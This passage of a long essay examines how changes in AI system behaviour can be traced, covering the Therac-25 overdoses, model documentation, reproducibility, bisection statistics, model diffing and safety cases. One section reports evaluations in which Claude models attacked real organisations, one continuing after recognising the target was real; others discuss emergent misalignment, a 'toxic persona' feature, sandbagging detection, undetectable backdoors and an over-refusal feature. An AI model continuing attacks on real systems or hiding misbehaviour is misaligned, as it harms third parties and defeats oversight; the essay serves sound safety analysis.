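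The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations indicated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000. The patient died five months after the overdose. Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the malfunction. AECL told the hospital that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and the machine gave a second patient a fatal overdose.

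This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the events with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort they reproduced Malfunction 54. The fault appeared only if the operator edited the entry quickly. The next day an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him how fast to type.

The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam. It should have checked for corrections throughout that time, but it cleared an internal marker after setting the first magnet and then stopped checking. A separate routine positioned the turntable, so if the operator finished a correction within the eight seconds, the turntable could move to its electron position while the beam stayed at its X-ray setting. The fault would never appear if the operator typed slowly, as engineers tend to do when they test a machine carefully.

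The Therac-20 had the same error. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began to use the machine, then stopped blowing for months. After the accidents in Tyler, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing triggered the error. The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam off every time, so nobody had been hurt or had looked for a software fault.

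The same problem as in the shop example affected real patients. The older machine, the Therac-20, had not injured anyone through this error, and the new Therac-25's software had taken over some of the interlocks' work. The danger lay in the connection between these facts, because the interlocks had been preventing the software error from causing injuries. AECL's quality assurance manager could hardly have made that connection, because he apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used, not of the software itself.

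AECL also lost track of reports it had received. A clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, told the company about an overdose in July 1985, and a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspected one in January 1986. After the first accident in Tyler, Hager asked whether there had been others, and AECL's staff told him they knew of none.

One document did harm through a claim it included. AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton accident either, but it suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, redesigned the mechanism and told hospitals that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. The company admitted in its final report on the accident that it could not be certain of the cause. Staff in Yakima later cited the claimed improvement as one reason they had not believed their machine could have malfunctioned.

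Leveson and Turner had little direct information about how AECL developed the software and inferred much of it from letters and court testimony. They recommended that engineers record the reasons for design decisions so that later modifications do not undo them by accident. They also recommended that makers of dangerous machines keep the hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Looking back thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where such hardware backups remain, software often controls them.

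### What documents about AI systems record

AI developers now use several standard kinds of document, each of which describes a different part of a system.

| Document | What it usually records | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A model's purpose, test results and known limits | The chips and serving software behind a particular answer |
| Datasheet | Where a dataset came from, how people collected and cleaned it, and which uses suit it | What a model learned from the data |
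| AI bill of materials | The models, datasets and software in a system, with their versions and suppliers | How those parts affect one another |

A bill of materials is the most useful of these for tracing a change. An engineer can compare the lists from before and after the change, and each difference is a possible cause. But the shop's list would correctly show a memory, a set of manuals and a new version of the input software without showing that together they delete the system prompt. The model card would not change, because the model is the same.

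A detailed list can also include a part without explaining why it matters. A complete bill of materials would include the optional package that determined which kernel ran in Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, but an engineer would still have to know that the package had this effect.

Companies often publish much less than this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, with IBM in first place and xAI and Midjourney at the bottom, according to an aicatnews piece with the same title.

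The average score in the 2024 edition of Stanford CRFM's transparency index was 58, and aicatnews describes the change since then as a sharp deterioration. Part of the fall may come from the measure itself. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team set stricter criteria for several of its 100 indicators and scored some companies for the first time.

The index also measures only what companies publish. A company may keep excellent internal records and publish none of them, so a low score does not show that its own staff cannot trace a change. But customers and outside researchers do have less information. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists flagship models by names such as "Claude 4" and "Llama 4", and a model's name does not specify the rest of its configuration.

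AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a review by Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, of more than 150 documents about 13 providers. The review considers, among other things, whether providers share information on how people use their models after release and whether they report incidents. Incident reports could help one company recognise a fault that another has already seen. Hager asked for this kind of help and did not get it.

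### When a model writes the code

Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged (accepted into the shared version of a program) in May 2026. The company's figure does not show who decided what the code should do.

If Naur is right, programmers acquire the theory of a program by building it. An engineer who reviews code written by a model may therefore understand it less well than if she had written it herself, even if the code is good. The model does not automatically keep that understanding either, because its weights stay the same while it works. Anything it worked out during a session is lost unless the software saves the text.

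Saving the text of a session is easy, though, and could make the records better than before. A stored session can contain the engineer's request, the alternatives the model considered and the tests it ran, which Shrobe and colleagues found programmers reluctant to write down. But a model can produce a plausible reason for a piece of code even when that reason didn't influence the code. A reader may also take a fluent explanation as a sign that somebody has checked it.

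Whether a model could itself hold a program's theory is an open question. Naur thought that no set of rules could, but a language model does not work from a written list of rules, so his argument does not settle the question. Engineers could test a model for his three abilities by asking it what each part of a program is for, why that part is the way it is, and where a new feature belongs, then comparing its answers with those of the people who designed the program. The 80% figure alone does not show how many programs at Anthropic still have someone who could answer these questions.

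### A test environment with two owners

Gaps can also open between organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies' computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic wrote the prompt, which told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Irregular, an outside partner, provided the test environment. Because the two misunderstood each other, the environment was connected to the internet without either of them knowing.

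In six test runs, the models reached real computers and gained access to the systems of three organisations.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the system was real, but continued |
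| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Fortune (2026) reported that the models "broke out" of the test environment. According to Anthropic, they used a path that was already open, and the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. The models' different responses show that operational failure is only part of the explanation, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour. But the network connection turned the exercise into a real attack, since the same actions in a sealed environment would have harmed nobody.

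The prompt was a written record of the configuration, and it was wrong. Finding the error required comparing the prompt, which gave a clear instruction, with the environment, which had a working connection. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped, and that it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible answer to the problem of many hands, because each organisation might otherwise expect the other to make the comparison.

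### What automatic records add

An engineer could object that most of these worries date from when documentation was kept in paper manuals. Version control, which programmers now use almost everywhere, stores every earlier version of a program with the author and date of each change. Automatic logs can record each request, setting and error. Together these records hold far more than any engineer remembers, and the company still has them after its engineers leave.

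The Therac-25 accidents support this objection. Hager could reproduce the malfunction because an operator happened to remember her keystrokes. A timestamped log of keystrokes would have given AECL the same information after the first accident in Tyler, three weeks before the second. Leveson and Turner recommend such records because without them investigators often cannot tell whether a sensor, a command or a moving part was at fault.

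The tests of 2026 also support it, up to a point. Logs can preserve facts that nobody wrote down, but they help only if someone reviews them. Anthropic had stored the transcripts, and when it began to review 141,006 runs on 23 July, it identified all three incidents within a day. But the earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been available for about three months before OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident prompted Anthropic to search for it. Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have reviewed their records more thoroughly.

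Version control records what changed, but it includes the reason only if the author wrote it down. Even a full explanation covers only what the author knew, so a note on Anthropic's 2024 workaround would not have mentioned the compiler fault behind it.

A log also cannot contain a combination that has not yet run. In the shop, the log would not show the missing system prompt until the software first deleted it during a long conversation, and then only if Chloe had thought to log deletions.

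A log also repeats the errors of the instruments it records. During the overdoses in Tyler, the beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the Therac-25's radiation detectors, which then gave a low reading. An automatic record of the first treatment would have contained the operator's rapid correction, which was the clue investigators needed, but it would also have contained the incorrect reading of 6 units that led her to press the key again.

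## How far a change in behaviour can be traced

Better records would have shortened most of the investigations described so far. An optimist could go further and argue that, with good enough records, engineers could trace any change in a digital system. The argument has four premises:

1. A digital system's complete state and its inputs fix what it does.
2. Engineers can record that state and those inputs.
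3. By replaying a case with one change undone, they can find the change that caused the new behaviour.
4. Finding the cause explains the behaviour.

If all four are true, engineers can reproduce, locate and explain any change someone has detected. The argument does not extend to predicting changes, because nobody can replay an event that has not happened yet.

### Does the state fix the behaviour?

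The best evidence that a change in behaviour can be traced comes from the ReproFuse kernels, which always add numbers in the same order. With ordinary kernels, Cooper and colleagues had seen variation that looked like chance. When they repeated their runs on one GPU with ReproFuse and changed only the seed, every answer stayed the same in all twelve combinations of model and question set. If two tokens tie exactly, the software takes the one with the lower number in the model's vocabulary, so ties don't introduce variation either.

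Running the same computation again reproduces behaviour less reliably in systems with analogue parts, such as the noisy BrainScaleS-2 chip and Thompson's temperature-sensitive circuit. Defective digital chips can be just as irregular, since some of their errors almost never recur when the computation is repeated.

An optimist can defend the premise by counting temperature and electric charge as part of a system's state. But no ordinary log contains these quantities, so the claim that engineers can record everything becomes harder to defend.

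### What a log would have to contain

A log can be much smaller than the computation it describes, because a replay recomputes the model's internal values. If a model has 32 layers and each passes on 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, storing those numbers takes about 260 kilobytes per token, or 260 megabytes for a 1,000-token answer. The text of the answer takes about 4 kilobytes. If the system is deterministic, engineers can replay the run with only the text, the seed, the settings, the results that tools returned, and the exact versions of the weights, software and chip.

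Privacy is the hardest objection to overcome. Engineers need a record of a conversation to replay it exactly, so a company that promises to delete its users' messages gives up exact replay. It can ask users to submit conversations that went wrong, as OpenAI did with its feedback command for Codex. But then it collects only the cases somebody noticed, and misses the small changes that are hardest to find in other ways.

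Making runs reproducible can also slow a system down, by amounts that vary widely. Deterministic training added almost no time at ByteDance, while batch-invariant kernels noticeably slow matrix multiplication. A replay also needs the old configuration in working order. A company that has sold its old chips, or a hospital that cannot reverse an update, may be unable to replay even a perfect log.

Engineers also have to know what to log, and they often don't learn that a detail matters until it has caused trouble. A log that listed only the main programs, for example, would have left out the optional package that affected Clef's answers.

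### One cause among 64 changes

Suppose that engineers have made 64 changes since a system last behaved well, and that exactly one of them caused a fault. Testing them one at a time could take 63 tests. Halving is much faster. An engineer starts from the old version and adds 32 of the changes. If the fault appears, the cause is among those 32, and if it doesn't, the cause is among the others. The next test adds half of the remaining candidates, and so on:

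64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

Each test halves the number of changes that could be responsible, so six tests are enough for 64 changes (2⁶ = 64) and ten are enough for a thousand. ByteDance's SDCHunter begins its search for a defective GPU by splitting the cluster in a similar way.

This works only if every test gives the right result. If each test is right 90% of the time, the chance that all six are right is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The engineer can improve this by repeating each test and taking the majority result. Running each test three times raises the chance to 84% and takes 18 tests in total. Running each five times raises it to 95% and takes 30.

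Interactions between changes cause a worse failure, which repeating the tests cannot fix. Suppose the fault appears only when two of the 64 changes are present together. However the engineer divides the list, those two will end up in different halves at some step. After that, no test shows the fault, so the engineer keeps assuming that the cause is in the untested half and ends with a single change that may be harmless. The engineer can catch the mistake by adding that change alone to the old version and finding that the fault does not appear.

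The engineer can solve this problem by searching in the other direction, starting from the new version and undoing half of the candidates while leaving everything else in place. Undoing either change in the pair removes the fault, so six tests find one of them and about six more find the other. But this search, like removing one component at a time, fails if two changes each cause the fault independently. A change that hides a fault, as Anthropic's workaround did, can mislead the engineer in both directions.

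Many engineers instead search a system's history for the first version with the fault. They always find one, even when the fault comes from several changes interacting, but in that case they blame whoever made the last of those changes. In the shop whose assistant lost its rule about card numbers, they would have blamed Ana, Ben or Chloe, depending only on who finished last.

Engineers also cannot undo some changes separately. They have to remove a new chip together with the software written for it, so the smallest step they can reverse may contain dozens of changes.

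### How many trials a small change needs

Halving works only if a test can show whether the fault is present. One trial may be enough if the fault appears on every request, but to detect a slight fall in quality, the engineer has to compare success rates, which vary by chance.

Let p be the old success rate and d the size of the fall. A common standard asks for a test that detects a real fall 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The number of trials needed for each version is then roughly

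n ≈ 15.7 · p(1 − p) / d²

For a fall from 90% to 89%, this gives about 14,000 trials per version. Six steps of halving would need more than 80,000.

The number of trials needed rises quickly as the fall gets smaller, because d is squared. Anthropic's routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests. If a fault of that size spoiled half of the affected answers, overall success would fall by 0.4 percentage points, and detecting that fall would take about 88,000 trials per version.

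Engineers can reduce these numbers by choosing a better comparison.

| Comparison | Fall in success rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each version | 90% to 89% | 14,000 |
| Different questions, with 0.8% of requests affected and half of those spoiled | 90% to 89.6% | 88,000 |
| The same questions for both versions, with 2% of answers getting worse and 1% getting better | 90% to 89% | 2,400 |
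| Only the affected requests, with half of them spoiled | 90% to 40% | About 15 |

If an engineer asks the system the same questions before and after a change, they don't have to allow for one set of questions being harder than the other. Only the answers that changed affect the comparison. Using the same questions helps less when many answers change, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, as happens after quantization.

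The last row shows the benefit of logging which server handled each request. With that log, an engineer can compare the servers directly, and about 15 requests from each are as informative as 88,000 without it. But the engineer needs a reason to suspect the servers. Testing every possible difference would produce false alarms, about five for every hundred harmless comparisons at the 5% level.

### A date that looked like a hardware effect

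Engineers can attribute even a large, repeatable difference to the wrong cause if something else changed at the same time. Cooper and colleagues encountered this problem while comparing GPUs. The prompt template for one of their models, Llama-3.2, writes the current date into the system prompt. When a series of runs continued past midnight, the later runs received a different prompt, although the team had changed no settings.

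If one GPU ran before midnight and another after it, the change of date altered their answers, and the difference looked like an effect of the hardware. The same thing happened in comparisons between seeds. The date made answers diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts in GPU comparisons that would otherwise have shown no divergence.

That figure would not have seemed suspicious by itself, because with ordinary BF16 kernels the three GPUs did give different texts on between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and the question set. But the date also affected runs with ReproFuse, whose linear layers give identical results on every GPU, so the hardware could have caused very little of the difference in those runs. The other two models had no date in their templates and did not show the effect.

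Comparing the input tokens before comparing the answers would expose this mistake immediately. The team now sets the date to a fixed value. The researchers found the cause, so an optimist can fairly count the case as a success. But they were testing a method that should have produced almost no divergence, which is an advantage most investigators lack. Someone who expects hardware to cause some differences has much less reason to question a result of 37.6%.

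### Undoing a change in the training data

Engineers can reverse a software update in minutes, but they have to retrain a model to undo a change in its training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, that researchers rarely retrain models at a realistic scale because of the cost. They describe one exception, in which a team trained three models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The team filtered the data differently for each model and showed that filtering could remove knowledge related to dangerous biology.

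An experiment that takes less compute starts from a saved checkpoint and continues the training several times, with one difference between the runs. It can show the effect of anything that happened after the checkpoint, but not the effect of earlier training, which can matter more. Barez and colleagues cite work in which the same poor data did permanent damage early in training but not later.

Influence functions try to avoid retraining altogether. They estimate how an answer would have changed if a particular training example had counted for slightly more or less. One related method, TracIn, compares the gradients of different texts. Let gₖ(z) be the gradient for a training example z at checkpoint k, and gₖ(a) the gradient for the answer a that needs explaining. The estimated influence is the sum, over all checkpoints, of

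gₖ(z) · gₖ(a)

This product is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions, in which case learning z also raised the probability of a. The separate terms show when in training the example had the most effect.

OpenAI's engineers could have used such a score to look for the source of the goblins. But the method adds up the effects of individual examples, so it can miss an effect that arises only when two kinds of data are combined. It also identifies influential examples without showing why they affected the model as they did.

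### From a cause to a mechanism

Sometimes finding the cause does explain the behaviour. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Code was deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, which was enough to explain why the model had become forgetful.

In the insecure-code experiments, researchers knew what had caused GPT-4o's malicious answers because they had added the training data themselves. But they could not explain why training on insecure code would affect answers on other subjects, so they had little basis for predicting which other training data would have the same effect.

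Interpretability researchers try to trace a change in behaviour by studying a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. In one technique, activation patching, a researcher runs the old and new versions on the same prompt, copies the activations at one layer from the old version into the new one, and lets the new version finish. If it gives the old answer, the difference between the versions passes through that layer.

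Patching locates a difference but does not explain it. Barez and colleagues point out that a model often processes the same information in several places, and that a part with a strong effect on the answer may be only a small piece of the mechanism. An engineer can know that a model's hostility passes through layer 20 without knowing what layer 20 computes.

To read the activations, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite them as a sum of a few items from a very long list. If h is the set of activations for one token, then

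h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, or pattern of activations, and each z is the strength of that pattern. For any one token, almost all the strengths are zero. Researchers call the patterns features and try to work out what each one represents by reading the texts on which it is strongest. Model diffing means comparing features or other internal structures between two models.

### The persona explanation

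Wang and colleagues used model diffing to study why narrow training made GPT-4o broadly malicious. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. They then measured each feature's strength on a set of test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 features that had strengthened most.

A feature can become more active without affecting behaviour, so the team tested the features by steering. They added each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o and checked whether its answers became misaligned. Ten features had strong effects. Subtracting their directions from the activations of the fine-tuned models made those models' answers less misaligned.

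The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play jailbreaks. The team named it the "toxic persona". Several of the others were related to sarcasm.

These results may arise because a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from the text it is first trained on. Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars would strengthen a villain, because a stronger villain makes such advice more probable. The villain's opinions about money, power and other people would then also appear when a user asks about something else.

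The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. It had already become clearly stronger when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, but the ordinary tests found no misalignment until bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

Steering in both directions is much better evidence than a correlation, but no single feature reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model's misbehaviour. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it wrong about facts more often. Different training sets also strengthened different mixtures of features.

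Another objection is that a feature found in a misaligned model might describe the misalignment without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) answers this by identifying the relevant directions before any model had received the harmful training. It also compares their effects with those of random directions, to rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effects.

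Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering a single feature made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering it the opposite way returned misaligned models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for texts connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the characters come from the original training text.

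It is not settled whether harmful fine-tuning shifts a model towards a villainous character or damages its ability to keep its characters distinct and stable. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that such damage may occur. It proposes an experiment to separate the two explanations, in which researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while preserving the way it plays other characters. If its usual helpful character still became harmful, a shift towards a villain could happen without that damage.

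Wang and colleagues also describe their case as relatively easy. They knew which behaviour to explain, they had questions that brought it out, and a grading model could recognise it. The fine-tuning was short, so the models were still similar enough for one autoencoder to fit both. When the researchers ordered the features without using the misalignment questions, the toxic persona and three sarcastic features still ranked in the top 100. But they did not know how to test which features mattered without a known misbehaviour to measure.

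### Comparing models without knowing what to look for

An autoencoder trained on the old model may have no entry for something that only the new model has learned. Researchers therefore also use crosscoders, which learn one list of features for several models at once, as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains. Each feature has a separate direction in each model. If ‖d_A‖ and ‖d_B‖ are the lengths of those directions in models A and B, the feature's share in A is

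R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 0.5 means that the models share the feature, and a value near 1 suggests that it belongs only to A.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) modified this method to reserve part of the list for each model. When they compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature in gpt-oss-20b that controlled refusals on copyright grounds, which they had not known to look for. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the text it was supposed to quote.

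Most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to a single model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depended on chance. To compare a Llama and a Qwen model, the researchers trained the crosscoder three times from different random starting points. A feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs, but a feature in Llama for the belief that America is exceptional appeared in only two. The researchers recommend using the method for an initial search and testing whatever it finds separately.

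Crosscoders are weak at detecting small changes because they are trained to reproduce most of the activations accurately, and a narrow fine-tune alters only a few. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a second training goal of reproducing the difference between the two models. The new version found features that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten models they tested. These models had between one and nine billion weights, and other researchers had trained each one to behave in a known way.

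False alarms remain common because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents an idea, and current methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating any feature that seems to belong to only one model as a hypothesis.

Simpler methods can work as well without examining a model's internals. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran a model and its fine-tuned copy on ordinary web text, listed the tokens whose logits had risen most at each position, and counted which tokens appeared most often. A model trained on false facts about baking gave extra weight to "cake" even in unrelated text. The method revealed the subject of the training better than an established method based on activations, especially when the training data also contained ordinary text. In models with planted biases, it pointed to roughly a third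 of the biases without any targeted questions.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared models using only their finished answers. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users and asked another language model to describe how the answers differed. When they compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found changes that Google had not documented. For example, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

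They also tested a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. Neither this method nor one based on a sparse autoencoder found the assumption. Both detected that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, but this was only a side effect. The assumption was never visible in the answers to those prompts, so no method that uses only the answers could have found it.

Automated comparison produces many possible differences, some of them due to chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) applies a strict statistical test to each one. The method recovered changes the researchers had made on purpose and found side effects they had not intended, although the results depended on which prompts they used.

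Human investigators also find the task hard. Kocher and colleagues describe a competition in which teams tried to uncover the effects of 52 hidden biases, and some failed after tens of hours of work. In another competition, investigators had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming and classified only one correctly. Detection also has a theoretical limit when somebody plants a change on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted changes cannot be detected by any efficient test.

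### Does a finding hold on another configuration?

An explanation of one version of a model may not apply to the next. Barez and colleagues report that the parts of a model that carry out a task can change during training while its performance on the task stays the same. Switching off the part that was responsible for a task in last month's version might therefore have no effect on that task in this month's version.

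Some findings carry over from one model to another. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama flatter its users and used their crosscoder to translate it into Qwen's activations, where it produced very similar flattery. The political features had almost no effect outside the model where they were found. Broad traits may transfer more easily than specific ones, but two comparisons between models are too few to establish a rule.

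Quantized copies give more reason for caution, because their weights differ only slightly from the original's. In both Kadadekar's and Kaya's tests, the internal pattern linked to refusal did not reliably predict how often such copies refused. An engineer who relied on that pattern could miss a dangerous copy or reject a safe one.

Moving a model to another GPU does not change its weights, so its features should mean much the same there. But those features will not explain a change in its answers that began with a difference in rounding, because the model has learned nothing new.

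Model diffing also covers only part of the configuration. The compiler fault that degraded Claude Haiku 3.5 was in the sampler, which runs after the model's last layer. An engineer comparing the model's activations before and after the fault appeared could have found no difference, even though users were getting worse answers.

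## What a change does to the case that a system is safe

Someone who must vouch for an AI system, such as a hospital manager or a regulator, needs to know whether the tests it passed before a change are still valid afterwards. They rarely need to know which feature or rounding step altered an answer.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers in dangerous industries write an assurance case, often called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the method formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers maintain the document from the start of development until they decommission the system. The standard definition limits the case to "a given application in a given operating environment".

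*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to the most capable AI models. It also requires developers to state the conditions under which their argument holds. They must show that the system is safe enough, not just that they followed a standard or ran the best available tests.

Suppose the shop whose assistant lost its rule about card numbers had prepared such a case beforehand. The claim is that the assistant asks for a card number in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The evidence is that it never did so in 3,000 test conversations. The argument from this evidence to the claim depends on several premises.

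| Premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The test conversations resemble real ones | Customers write much longer messages than the testers did |
| The tests are independent | The testers reworded ten conversations 300 times each |
| The checker recognises a failure | It searches for "card number", but the assistant asks for "the long number on the front" |
| The system tested is the system in use | Engineers have since replaced a chip, a program or a component |

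The last premise is easy to leave unwritten because it is usually true on the day the testers finish. In the shop, it became false when the last of Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's changes went live. The safety case would still have looked correct, because the assistant had passed 3,000 tests.

### How similar the new system has to be

Operators change their systems so often that the premise, taken literally, seldom stays true for long. Some claims may need only a weaker kind of sameness.

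| Grade of sameness | Meaning | Evidence needed | Claims that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | The same input gives exactly the same output | Matching outputs on many inputs, and a reason in the design to expect a match on the rest | Any claim about those outputs |
| Equal statistics | Single answers may differ, but each kind of answer is as common as before | Many trials of both configurations, and a limit on the difference that could remain | Claims about the rates that the testers measured |
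| Behaviour within a stated limit | Anything may change as long as the system does not cross the limit | Tests of the limit on the new configuration, or a separate mechanism that enforces it | Only the claim about that limit |

Matching outputs in tests do not prove that two configurations always give identical bits, because they may differ at a batch size nobody tried. Engineers also need a reason to expect identical bits, such as kernels that always add numbers in the same order. They have to compare the whole path from input to output, because kernels like ReproFuse's cover only part of it.

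Testers often claim that two versions of a system have equal statistics on too little evidence. If each version answers 100 questions and scores 90%, the true difference between them could be as large as eight percentage points. Narrowing that to one point takes about 7,000 trials of each version, and even then the testers have shown only that the averages are nearly the same. Many individual answers may have changed, as they did in the drone study, so a claim about what a drone does in one situation would need its own test.

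A stated limit can still hold after much larger changes if something outside the model enforces it. The shop could add ordinary code that blocks any message asking for payment details, and the code would work the same way after a change of chip, compiler or model. The Therac-20's protective circuits enforced a limit in this way when they kept the beam off despite the software error. But the limit covers only what its designers thought to include, so an assistant that cannot ask for card numbers can still give a customer dangerous advice about a product.

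### What 3,000 tests without a failure show

If the assistant fails in a proportion p of conversations, the probability that it passes n independent tests without a single failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this comes to about 0.05, so an assistant that failed in at least one conversation in 1,000 would pass all the tests at most 5% of the time. In statistical terms, the tests support a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

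With n tests and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Claiming a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. The shop's result still allows a failure rate just under 0.1%, which would mean nearly 100 failures a day if the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day.

Now suppose that engineers move the assistant to a new type of chip. Let q be the proportion of conversations in which the new chip gives a different answer. The new configuration can fail only where the old one failed or where the answer has changed, so

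p(new) ≤ p(old) + q

If the answers are identical to the last bit, q is zero and the limit of 0.1% still applies. If 2% of the answers have changed, the old tests support a limit of 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. The real rate is probably much lower, because most changed answers will be harmless, but the old tests cannot show this. With ordinary kernels, a new type of GPU can change most of a model's answers, as it did in Cooper and colleagues' tests. The old tests would then support almost no useful claim about the model on the new GPU.

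If the shop has kept the test conversations, it can recover most of the evidence with little work. Its engineers run all 3,000 on the new chip, and a program picks out the answers that changed, about 60 of them. People have to judge only those. If none contains a request for a card number, the new configuration has itself passed 3,000 tests, so the 0.1% limit applies to it.

This shortcut has two weaknesses. In a long conversation, a real customer would have replied differently to a changed answer, so the stored replies may no longer fit. And if the engineers keep adjusting the new version until it passes these conversations, passing them is little evidence of how it will handle others.

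### Why a steady average score is weak evidence

Many operators check an update by comparing its average score on a standard test with the old version's. Suppose the update makes a serious failure ten times as common, from one answer in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Even if the test counts every such failure as a wrong answer, the expected score falls by only 0.09 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions that the system usually gets 90% right, chance alone typically moves the score by about one percentage point.

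A much bigger test would reduce the effect of chance, but the average could still hide the failure, because a wrong delivery date and a request for a card number each count as one mistake. If the update also corrects a few more delivery dates, the average rises while the system becomes more dangerous. Similarly, the quality scores of some of Kadadekar's compressed models held up while the models refused far fewer harmful requests.

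Counting the serious failure directly works much better. In 3,000 tests designed to provoke it, the updated system has a 95% chance of failing at least once, compared with 26% for the old system. A single failure would not prove that the update made the failure more likely, but it would give the engineers a reason to run more tests. But they can count only failures they have thought of. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o.

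### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, relies on a similar premise, that the tested system is the one in use. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants and some medical devices. The provider of such a system must complete a conformity assessment. *Article 3*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, defines this as the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the requirements. Under *Article 43* in the same copy, the system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using it.

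A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper to which member companies including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input, discusses how hard this definition is to apply. In one example, a human resources department uses the vendor's own settings page to lower the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted. This may change the risks even though nobody has altered the code or the training data.

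When a modified system needs a new assessment, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected, according to the Commission's "Blue Guide" to product rules, which CERRE cites. Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after its release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and included them in the technical documentation.

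This exception and the definition give providers a choice. A provider that describes many possible changes in its first assessment does more work at first but can make more of those changes later without a new assessment. CERRE calls this choice strategic because it determines who must reassess the system.

If another company makes the substantial modification, that company legally becomes the system's provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) strengthened the original provider's duties to the new one. The original provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways in which the system fails, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

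The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

| Type of system | The rules apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems | The first significant change to their design after the relevant date |
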